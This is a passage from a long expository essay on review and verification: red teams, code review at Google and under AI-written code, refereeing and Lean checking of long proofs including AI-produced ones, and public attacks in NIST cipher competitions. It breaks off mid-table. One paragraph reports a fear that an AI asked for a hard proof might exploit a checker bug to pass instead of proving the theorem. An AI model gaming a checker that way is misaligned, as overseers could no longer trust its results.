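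A sponsor can also use a red team for show. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an exercise nobody takes seriously is worse than none, because people trust the plan more once it seems to have passed a test. The opposite abuse is the "hatchet job", in which a sponsor who already opposes a project commissions a red team to destroy it. The way a team's success is measured can also bias it against a project. The Air Force's red team counted it as a success when its findings changed a development plan or a purchase. This measure guards against the team being ignored, but gives it no credit for confirming that a plan is sound.

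The board found that organisations often call in a red team only after they have spent too much to change course easily. It also warned that heavy criticism too early can doom promising ideas. A premortem suits a new plan better, because the plan's owner keeps control and can discard far-fetched causes of failure.

### Why the exercise has to end

A clever critic can always think of another way for a plan to fail. If a red team may keep objecting until it is satisfied, it holds a veto, whatever its charter calls it. At the error rates from the earlier calculation, with a mistaken objection in 10% of rounds and a decision owner who dismisses 80% of them, these shares of sound work survive repeated, independent rounds:

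| | One round | Twelve monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The red team can veto | 90% | 28% |
| A decision owner rules | 98% | 78% |

Either safeguard helps, and the two together nearly remove the problem. The drawback is that one round misses flaws that later rounds might catch. But the same team will tend to miss the same flaws again, so bringing in a new team at the next gate is usually more useful than keeping the old one. This is one reason to follow the ministry's advice and form a red team for a particular project. The last of the Defense Science Board's steps for a red team that helps a chief executive change a whole organisation is to disband the team.

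The end date also puts pressure on the manager who sponsored the review. While the review is open, the manager can put off an unpopular decision by asking for more analysis. Once the report is in, the manager has to change the plan, accept the risk or cancel the project. A written reply to each finding would let others see which objections the manager had dismissed and why.

Some red teams have good reason to be permanent. The US Navy set one up in the early 1970s to look for ways the Soviet Union might find and destroy its missile submarines. It was still running when the board reported in 2003, and had added terrorism and security in port to its studies. The threat kept changing, so no single review could have settled whether the submarines were safe. The team had full access to technical details and reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections.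 The submarines could stay at sea while the team looked for weaknesses, because any weakness it found went to that official for a decision and did not automatically stop operations.

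## Code review in software engineering

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change to a program, usually before the change goes into use. By 2016 Google's programmers were making about 20,000 changes every working day, so even a short wait for each one added up. Over about 50 years, software teams have cut code review from a formal meeting of four people to a task that one colleague can often finish in under an hour.

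### Fagan's inspections

Formal code review came from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a team of four: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project, who ran the inspection. The designer first explained the work, and everyone then studied the documents alone. The team then met, and one member, usually the coder, paraphrased the material aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others looked for errors.

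When someone found an error, the moderator wrote down its type and severity and the team moved on. Nobody was to look for a solution during the session, because redesigning the program would distract the team from inspecting it. Sessions lasted two hours at most, since people found fewer errors after that. The programmer then fixed everything on the list, and the moderator checked the fixes. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan also insisted that managers keep the error counts out of performance appraisals.

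At the insurer Aetna, inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements in a 4,439-statement program. Later tests found eight more per thousand, and nobody found any during acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The inspectors therefore caught 82% of the known errors, compared with the 29% that medical reviewers caught in the BMJ experiment. But this was one small program, and the 82% leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

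Fagan also measured whether inspections saved more time than they took. In a study at IBM, for every thousand lines of code, inspecting the design saved 94 programmer-hours and inspecting the code saved another 51. A further inspection, after programmers had tested each unit, took 20 hours more than it saved.

A full inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours and required four busy people to meet at the same time. Fagan believed that reviewers found far more errors in the meeting than in preparation. *Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2007) reports that later research indicated that people found most defects while reading alone, and that the meeting mainly combined their lists. The meeting was therefore the obvious part to drop. Open-source programmers, who rarely shared a building, were already sending each other changes by email, and web tools later let reviewers comment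 on particular lines when it suited them.

### One change at Google

Suppose a Google programmer discovers that a calendar shows the wrong date in leap years and writes a 20-line fix. In *Critique*, Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs describe how the company's review tool handles such a change. When the programmer uploads it, automatic analysers look for common mistakes and untidy formatting. The programmer sees the change exactly as a reviewer will, and can catch errors before asking for a review. When the programmer does ask, the tool runs the project's tests and blocks the request if any fail, so reviewers don't spend time on a fix that breaks the calendar in ordinary years.

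The tool can suggest reviewers, favouring people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files. The reviewer reads the new lines next to the old ones and might ask for a test covering the year 2100, which is not a leap year. By default such a comment is "unresolved", and the author has to change the code or reply. The reviewer can also leave comments that need no action. An early version of the tool let reviewers mark a change as needing more work, but Google removed that rating, so a reviewer who dislikes a change now has to name something specific to fix.

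*Software Engineering at Google* describes three kinds of approval that every code change at the company needs. Another engineer must confirm that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. Someone who owns that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language must approve the style. One reviewer usually gives all the necessary approvals, so a change doesn't usually have to wait for three people. An author who owns the code and is qualified in the language needs only the first approval. The reviewer may also approve a change while comments are still open and trust the author to deal with them.

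The author then commits the change, which adds it to the shared code. If it causes trouble, another programmer needs only seconds to prepare a rollback, a new change that undoes it. In an emergency, the author can commit first and get the review afterwards.

### Better, not perfect

Google's code review guide tells reviewers to favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it isn't perfect (quoted in Willison, 2019). Almost any code could be better, so a reviewer who held out for the best version could object indefinitely. Under this rule, the reviewer compares the change with the existing code, so the leap-year fix only has to leave the calendar better than it was.

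*Notes for Google's Code Review best practice doc*, a summary of the guide, describes how reviewers start minor comments with "Nit:", short for nitpick, to show that the author may ignore them. Without the label, an author can't easily tell a minor suggestion from a blocking objection, and may spend an afternoon on something the reviewer hardly cared about. The guide also puts facts ahead of personal preferences. If the author shows that several approaches are equally good, the author's choice stands.

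Google expects a new project to settle big design questions in a separate design review, and code review is not the place to reopen them. The company also limits how far teams can object when a program makes changes across the whole codebase. Each team may check the edits to its own files, but no team can veto the whole operation, and complaints about the operation go to an oversight group.

The standard's weakness is that a series of small improvements can still produce muddled code. Google admits that it is sometimes harder to see how small changes fit into a larger plan, and that some of its engineers dislike the preference for them.

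### What reviewers find

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed picture of this system, though it is now dated. It draws on logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, interviews with 12 employees and 44 survey responses. The median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections. The median review finished in under four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier measurements at AMD, at Microsoft and on Google's own Chrome OS.

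All 44 respondents considered code review at Google valuable, though six disagreed that the review of their latest change had been a good use of their time. Only two said a comment had found a bug. Interviewees also described reviewers who dragged out a review or withheld approval to make a colleague behave differently. The researchers excluded changes that were never committed, so it is impossible to tell from the logs how often this stopped a sound change.

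Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of teams at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that programmers and managers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only about one in seven of the 570 review comments they classified concerned a defect. About twice as many suggested improvements to working code, such as making it easier to read. Review also spread knowledge of the code around the team. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly so that programmers would write code that others could understand.

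Review may still prevent defects, if only because authors take more care when they know someone will look. In 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues compared components of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that a component could have up to two extra defects after release if many of its changes had not been reviewed, and up to five if reviewers had taken little part in the discussion. These figures suggest that a reviewer who approves everything without comment adds little protection, but they do not prove that review prevented the defects, because teams that neglect review may neglect other things too.

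### Waiting for a reviewer

Nobody is reading a change for most of the time it spends in review. The median Google reviewer spent 2.6 hours a week on reviews, and the median number of changes reviewed was four, or roughly 40 minutes per change. At companies where approval took 15 hours or more, waiting probably took up far more of that time than reading.

Microsoft and Meta have both tried to speed up code review with automated reminders. Microsoft's researchers built a program called Nudge, which predicted how long each change should take and, once it was overdue, messaged whoever was holding it up, whether the author or a reviewer. In 147 code repositories, overdue changes that got a reminder were completed 60% faster than those that did not. Meta ran a randomised experiment with more than 30,000 engineers, using a bot that prompted the most likely reviewer when nobody had touched a change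 for 24 hours. Time in review fell by 6.8%, and the time to a reviewer's first action by 9.9%. Microsoft's figure is larger partly because it covers only changes that were already late. Reminders can speed up review without shortening the reading itself, but they work only while reviewers have time to spare.

### When AI writes the code

Code reviewers now have much less time for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of changes per engineer within a year. The company met that target in ten months, and by then it labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

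| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers responded mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the changes.

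The share of changes that programmers later reverted (undid) did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It also fits Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few review comments concern defects, since dropping some comments should then let through few extra defects. But the revert rate is weak evidence of whether people still understand the code, and Google began reviewing code mainly so that people would understand it. He and colleagues warn that their measures also miss outages and slow damage to the code. The company they studied had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may not see the same gains.

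Figures from vendors look worse. Hyrax (2026) summarises a Faros AI report based on records from 22,000 developers. As teams' use of AI rose, median time in review increased by 441.5%, merges with no review by 31.3%, and incidents per change by 243%. These numbers come second-hand from a commercial report, and other things may have changed as the teams adopted AI. However, they include incidents, which the study of the 802 developers could not measure.

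### Whether review is now the bottleneck

At the company He and colleagues studied, human review would have become the bottleneck if the company had kept requiring it. The company kept pace by letting changes bypass human reviewers, and late in the period it approved some changes automatically. So output doubled partly because the company required less human approval.

Across the industry, AI tools have increased coding activity much more than finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AI tools of all kinds together raised commits (saved code changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects a developer worked on by 50% and releases by only 30%.

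Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to AI output and human effort being poor substitutes for each other. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. Suppose that incoming code X and human effort H matter equally at some stage of production, and that both start at 1. A standard formula for the stage's output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles X while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, output could rise by only 26% without more human effort.

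That human effort includes not only review but also deciding what to build, making the pieces work together and preparing a release. Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in the app stores they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Review is probably one of the tightest constraints on merging code, but faster review alone would not give people proportionally more software they want.

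### AI as the reviewer

Many teams have responded by having another AI review the code first. Early trials mostly measured what programmers did with the AI's comments. At the appliance maker Beko, Umut Cihan and colleagues found in 2024 that programmers resolved 74% of an AI reviewer's comments, but the average time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. By contrast, the software company Atlassian later reported that changes closed about 31% faster with its own AI reviewer, and that about 39% of the tool's comments led to an edit.

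Neither result gives a catch rate, because a programmer may act on a comment that was wrong or trivial. Measuring one would require planting known flaws in the code, as the BMJ experiment did with medical papers. At the company with 802 developers, the revert rate stayed flat while AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. This is encouraging, but AI review, human review and everything else changed at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. There is also reason to expect shared blind spots when similar models write and review the same code, because the errors of different language models are strongly correlated.

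Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, argues that every change should come with evidence that it works, such as automated tests and a manual check, so that reviewers can concentrate on risk and intent. This makes the author, who can now produce code far faster than a colleague can read it, responsible for showing that the code works. GitHub's *The executive's guide* adds that teams should still keep changes small, but that advice is getting harder to follow. Hyrax (2026) reports figures from another vendor, LinearB, in which AI-written changes at the 75th percentile for size ran to 408 lines, compared with 157 for changes written without AI.

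### Why one quick look is usually enough

Code review can be quick because a mistake in a small change is usually easy to undo. The rule from the discussion of untested objections implies that a reviewer who sees a 10% chance of a serious flaw should hold up a change only if the flaw would do more than nine times as much harm as the delay. Few flaws do that much harm when a rollback takes minutes. Automatic tests lower the chance of a flaw before the reviewer starts reading, and can reveal one quickly afterwards.

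Small changes are easier to undo as well as easier to review. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. A team that commits 50 changes separately can undo a faulty one and keep the rest. If it commits them as one bundle, the bundle has a 39% chance of containing at least one serious flaw, and undoing it also removes the sound changes.

Some software mistakes cannot be reversed. A rollback cannot recover a customer's deleted records if there is no backup, or make a leaked password secret again. Even ordinary code gets harder to remove over time, because other programmers build on it. Google has found that this can happen very soon after a commit, so a rollback that fixes one team's problem can break another team's work.

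## Refereeing and computer-checking long mathematical proofs

Mathematicians build on one another's theorems much as programmers build on one another's code, but they can't quickly roll back a mistake. Other papers may rely on a theorem for years before someone finds a mistake in it. Journal reviewers, called referees, therefore report on whether a proof is correct as well as whether the result is new and important enough to publish. Refereeing a short paper may take a few months, and a long one can take years.

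One false step can ruin a proof, so the risk grows with length. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each is independently 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. Authors can repair many mistakes once someone finds them, which means that far fewer theorems are false than this figure suggests. Referees rarely check every line. They concentrate on the steps that use the new idea, try the argument on simple cases, and ask whether it would also prove something false.

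The most useful thing a referee can report is a specific step that does not follow. For example, a short "proof" that 2 = 1 starts with a = b, where neither is zero. Then a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. A referee can object that the cancelling step divides by a − b, which is zero, and anyone can check this in a moment. The author must then repair the step or withdraw the proof. The referee does not have to show that the theorem is false, because the burden of proof stays with the author.

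### Four long proofs

| Proof | Length | Who checked it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem (1993) | About 200 pages | 6 referees | 2 months to find a gap, 13 more to repair it |
| Grigori Perelman, Poincaré conjecture (2002–03) | Under 70 pages | 3 teams of two | About 3½ years |
| Thomas Hales, Kepler conjecture (1998) | About 300 pages, plus computer code and data | 12 referees | Nearly 5 years to "99% certain", 11 more to a formal proof |
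| Shinichi Mochizuki, abc conjecture (2012) | About 500 pages | One journal's referees | 7½ years to acceptance, still in dispute |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993, and six referees divided the manuscript between them. One of them, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer emailing questions about his part. Wiles answered most of them quickly, but in late August Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, but the construction he used did not establish one.

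Katz had shown only that the argument failed to establish the limit, not that the limit was wrong. His objection stopped publication, but Wiles knew exactly where to work. In September 1994, he and his former student Richard Taylor found a way round the gap, using an approach that Wiles had earlier abandoned. They kept most of the original manuscript, as is common when an objection is this precise, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in May 1995.

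Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in three terse papers between November 2002 and July 2003, and never submitted it to a journal. The conjecture says that any finite three-dimensional space without an edge has the same basic shape as a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Three pairs of mathematicians set out to fill in the details: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. By mid-2006 each pair had written hundreds of pages. Kleiner and Lott reported some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, all of which could be fixed with Perelman's own methods.

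This is stronger evidence than three favourable referee reports, because someone who has to write out every step can't skim past a difficult one. It also took six specialists a large part of several years, and few theorems are famous enough to attract that much unpaid work.

Hales's proof addressed Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson reduced the problem to a very large number of cases and used computers to handle them. The *Annals* appointed 12 referees, who reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

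Hales could not answer the referees' remaining 1% of doubt because they had not named a faulty step. He therefore began a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, one written so that a computer program can check every step. He and more than 20 collaborators finished it in August 2014. They found and corrected errors in the original proof, none of which invalidated it. The project took eleven years, which is a long time to spend removing a small doubt about one theorem, but refereeing could not remove it.

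By contrast, a precise objection to Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has never been resolved. In the conjecture, a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor, c is their sum, and d is the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. Usually c is smaller than d. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30. Under the conjecture, for any ε above zero, c exceeds d^(1+ε) in only finitely many cases. In August 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the conjecture using his own theory, which few other people could follow.

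In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They reported a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, where the argument compares several copies of the real numbers. They said that the crucial inequality is no longer useful once the copies are matched consistently. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that his theory has to keep separate. In 2020 a journal of his own institute accepted the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Few experts outside his circle regard the matter as settled.

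Naming the step did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the step says and had no judge they both accepted. A computer check of a formal proof could fill that role. If a computer accepted a proof of a correctly stated version of Corollary 3.12, Scholze and Stix would have to concede. Failure to write a formal proof would not show that none exists, but it would leave the burden of proof with the author, as usual in mathematics.

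### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), is the one mathematicians use most. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Lean's shared library, Mathlib, as the main reason for choosing it. Mathlib holds a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked, so an author can cite its theorems without proving them again.

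Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the square of an even number is even. "n is even" means that some whole number k satisfies n = k + k, so the author must supply a number that, added to itself, gives n². That number is 2k², and one of Lean's algebra routines can show that (k + k)² = 2k² + 2k². The routine may be long and complicated, but nobody has to trust it, because it must produce a complete derivation and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the author had supplied k² instead, the routine could not have produced a derivation that the kernel would accept. The proof covers every even number, whereas ordinary software tests try a limited number of inputs.

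The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Xena, his blog about Lean. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right and compiles, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

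A theorem's statement is usually much easier to check than its proof, but some statements are very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The crucial definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

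### Dividing a proof among strangers

The Liquid Tensor Experiment showed that a group could formalise difficult new mathematics in a reasonable time. In December 2020 Scholze, the critic of Mochizuki's proof, publicly asked others to check a proof of his own. The theorem, from joint work with Dustin Clausen, was meant to support a new approach to geometry. Scholze thought it might be his most important result, but he still had small doubts about the details and suspected that nobody else had worked through them.

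Johan Commelin led the volunteers who took up the challenge in Lean. They wrote a "blueprint" that broke the proof into small lemmas and charted how the lemmas depended on each other. A contributor could choose one lemma and prove it knowing only its exact statement and the statements it relied on. The organisers did not have to judge how careful each contributor was, because Lean rejected any proof with a gap. Lean also checked that the lemmas fitted together. Referees who split a manuscript between them can easily miss problems with how the parts fit.

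By the end of May 2021, the group had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and it finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The proof was essentially right, and Commelin improved it by finding a simpler replacement for one advanced ingredient. Scholze said that answering the group's questions had taught him what made his argument work. Most authors get less than this from a referee, but few theorems attract a dozen capable people willing to spend 18 months on them.

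### Seventeen million lines

By 2026 AI could write the formal proofs itself. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A referee who read 100 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would have needed 85 years to finish it.

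The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They organised the check around four questions that Buzzard had published less than two weeks earlier.

| Question | How the checkers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
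| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

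The first answer depended on earlier work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the formal statement entered Mathlib, well before anyone had a proof. So nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit what the AI could prove. Registered reports protect a study in much the same way, by setting the question before the answer is known.

The machine checks were fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker, nanoda, checked the complete exported proof in less than 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. This matters because an author could otherwise declare the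 hard part to be an axiom and prove only the rest. The machine checks took far less time than the years Hales's 12 referees spent. Flyspeck's 11 years are not a fair comparison, because most of that time went into writing the formal proof.

### Can the checker be wrong?

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof pass, and AI has made this worry more serious. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few such bugs in Lean until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. Some users also feared that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI system do this unless someone asked it to.

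Lean's developers had long advised people to run important proofs through several checkers, expecting different programs to have different bugs. But separately written programs can share mistakes, as the 27 versions of the missile-defence program did. Breitner therefore supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. In principle, this rules out a class of errors that another ordinary checker would only make less likely.

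De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. He recommends also running a version written in a second programming language, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in both. The argument for trusting con-leche is slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. Even so, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to be wrongly accepted by several quite different programs, and nothing suggests that this happened.

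### Proofs without full coverage

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. This is the problem discussed earlier of papers building on a faulty theorem, although here the mistake stood for a day instead of years.

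About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is very weak evidence that formal checking works, because all three withdrawals trace back to a single error, and an error placed at random would have had about a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without code.

A paper can also come with Lean code that does not check its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with accompanying code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem was checked, even when Lean has made no mistake.

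The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists raised the same problem in a subtler form. The theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its AI's formal proof to a committee of five outside experts under the physicist David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say that the hard part was checking whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, not whether the proof was valid, "which a computer settles". At first the theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

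The committee kept the material private while it worked, which prevented everyone else from looking for flaws. On November 5, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians were pressing for publication. A week later, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, the committee had accepted the formal proof, but a 1,147-page written version was still unreleased. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems.

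Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. The weak first theorem supports them. But they concede that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. The delay's length should be fixed because an open-ended delay would let a committee block publication without ever naming a faulty step.

### What is left for people

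Lean can check that a proof is correct but not that its result matters, so people still have to judge importance. Referees used to do this while they checked the proof. A journal could now ask for formal code first and have referees spend their time on the statement and its importance. This would remove much of the labour that exhausted Hales's referees. Requiring code for every paper would block some sound proofs, however, because they use areas of mathematics for which nobody has written reliable formal definitions yet.

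Producing those definitions in a hurry is also risky. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome the idea of a complete formal library but warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage. That seems especially true of definitions, because Lean will catch a faulty proof whenever someone runs it, but a wrong definition can go unnoticed even when thousands of correct proofs depend on it.

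People also have to judge who deserves credit, because a formal proof does not record who first had an idea. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. Similar disputes arose before AI, as when Cao and Zhu had to publish an erratum acknowledging that part of their account of Perelman's proof came from Kleiner and Lott. An August 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function (Claude, 2026) uses a new arrangement. It lists the AI model as the author of the argument, one person as having posed the problem and guided the work, and two others as responsible for communicating the result. Readers can see which people should answer questions about it.

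Understanding a long proof takes longer than checking it. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with no paper that a person could read, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein began writing a guide to the argument with help from AI models. By November 22 the draft was 265 pages long and had reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler-looking claims, none of which it proved outright. Another group's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. A reader can study one component while assuming the others are correct, much as contributors to the Liquid Tensor Experiment did.

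Mathematicians want this understanding because a proof's ideas are often more useful than its conclusion, and because people who understand an argument can simplify it. AI can evidently do some of this simplifying too. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that it passed all the checks. Sernau's group also released an edition for human readers, which is about four times as long.

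## Public attack on candidates in cryptographic competitions

Nobody has yet proved that any practical cipher is secure. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system is as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but they must then assume that the problem is hard. They trust a design mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, so the usual way to test one is to publish it and invite attacks.

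An attacker can always try every possible key, but a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many for all the computers in the world to try. A break is a published attack that takes less work than the security level the designers claimed. For example, an attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ steps would break a cipher with a claimed security level of 2¹²⁸. Nobody could carry it out, but it would take about 260,000 times fewer steps than the designers claimed, and attacks tend to improve.

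### How NIST runs a competition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, chose the cipher AES, which now protects much of the world's data, through a public competition. NIST accepted 15 designs in 1998, and researchers broke five within a year. NIST then named five finalists and in 2000 picked Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers. A later competition for SHA-3, a method of computing short fingerprints of files, began with 51 designs, and Keccak won in 2012.

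In December 2016 NIST started a larger competition for post-quantum cryptography, systems meant to withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. It covered encryption and digital signatures. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. NIST later opened another competition for additional signature schemes because it wanted more variety than the first had produced.

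| | Main post-quantum competition | Additional signatures |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 69 designs (2017) | 40 designs (2023) |
| Second round | 26 (2019) | 14 (2024) |
| Third round | 15 (2020) | 9 (2026) |
| Selected so far | 4 in 2022, 1 in 2025 | None |

Before a competition opens, NIST publishes its requirements for security and performance. Each team submits a full description of its design, working code and its own assessment of the known attacks. Anyone may then send NIST an official comment, and under the rules in NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* the agency posts every relevant comment in full. NIST's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025) also encouraged researchers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and security proofs.

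At the end of a round, NIST, not the critics, decides which designs advance, and it publishes a report on its reasons. Teams that advance may change their designs before the next round, so a successful attack need not eliminate a design. In the first post-quantum round, for example, researchers broke the original version of a signature scheme called Picnic. Its team had already produced a version that avoided the attack, and NIST advanced that one.

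The reports vary in how much they explain. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) complains that the report on the first post-quantum round did not give the weight of each consideration or cover the rejected designs. A team rejected without explanation can't tell whether its design was unsafe, too slow or merely similar to a better one. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) wrote the report on the most recent cut, from 14 signature schemes to nine. According to Quantum Computing Report, the five rejected schemes were uncompetitive on performance or had security weaknesses.

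### What counts as a break

In its main post-quantum competition, NIST required that breaking any submission take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key. It estimated this at about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations, or "gates", because testing a single key takes many of them. A critic therefore knows that discrediting a design means showing an attack that needs fewer gates.

The most convincing way to show that a candidate is insecure is to run the attack. Bernstein's survey of the 69 submissions includes an attack that recovered an Edon-K secret in less than a minute and another that forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second. Once anyone can download the code and watch it recover a key, the matter is settled. The agreed tests discussed earlier also settle disputes, but the two sides have to negotiate those tests first.

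When an attack needs too much computation to run, critics have to estimate how much it would take, and estimates are easier to dispute. The designers of Kyber, an encryption scheme that NIST later selected, estimated that attacking its smallest version would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ gates. NIST's minimum lies inside that range, so no one could claim either a clear break or a clear margin of safety. Part of the uncertainty is how much to add for fetching data from memory, which Bernstein says NIST never clearly defined.

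### How many designs failed

Bernstein also counted how many of the 69 designs researchers had broken by November 2023. The last row below follows from his other figures.

| Group of designs | Number | Known broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
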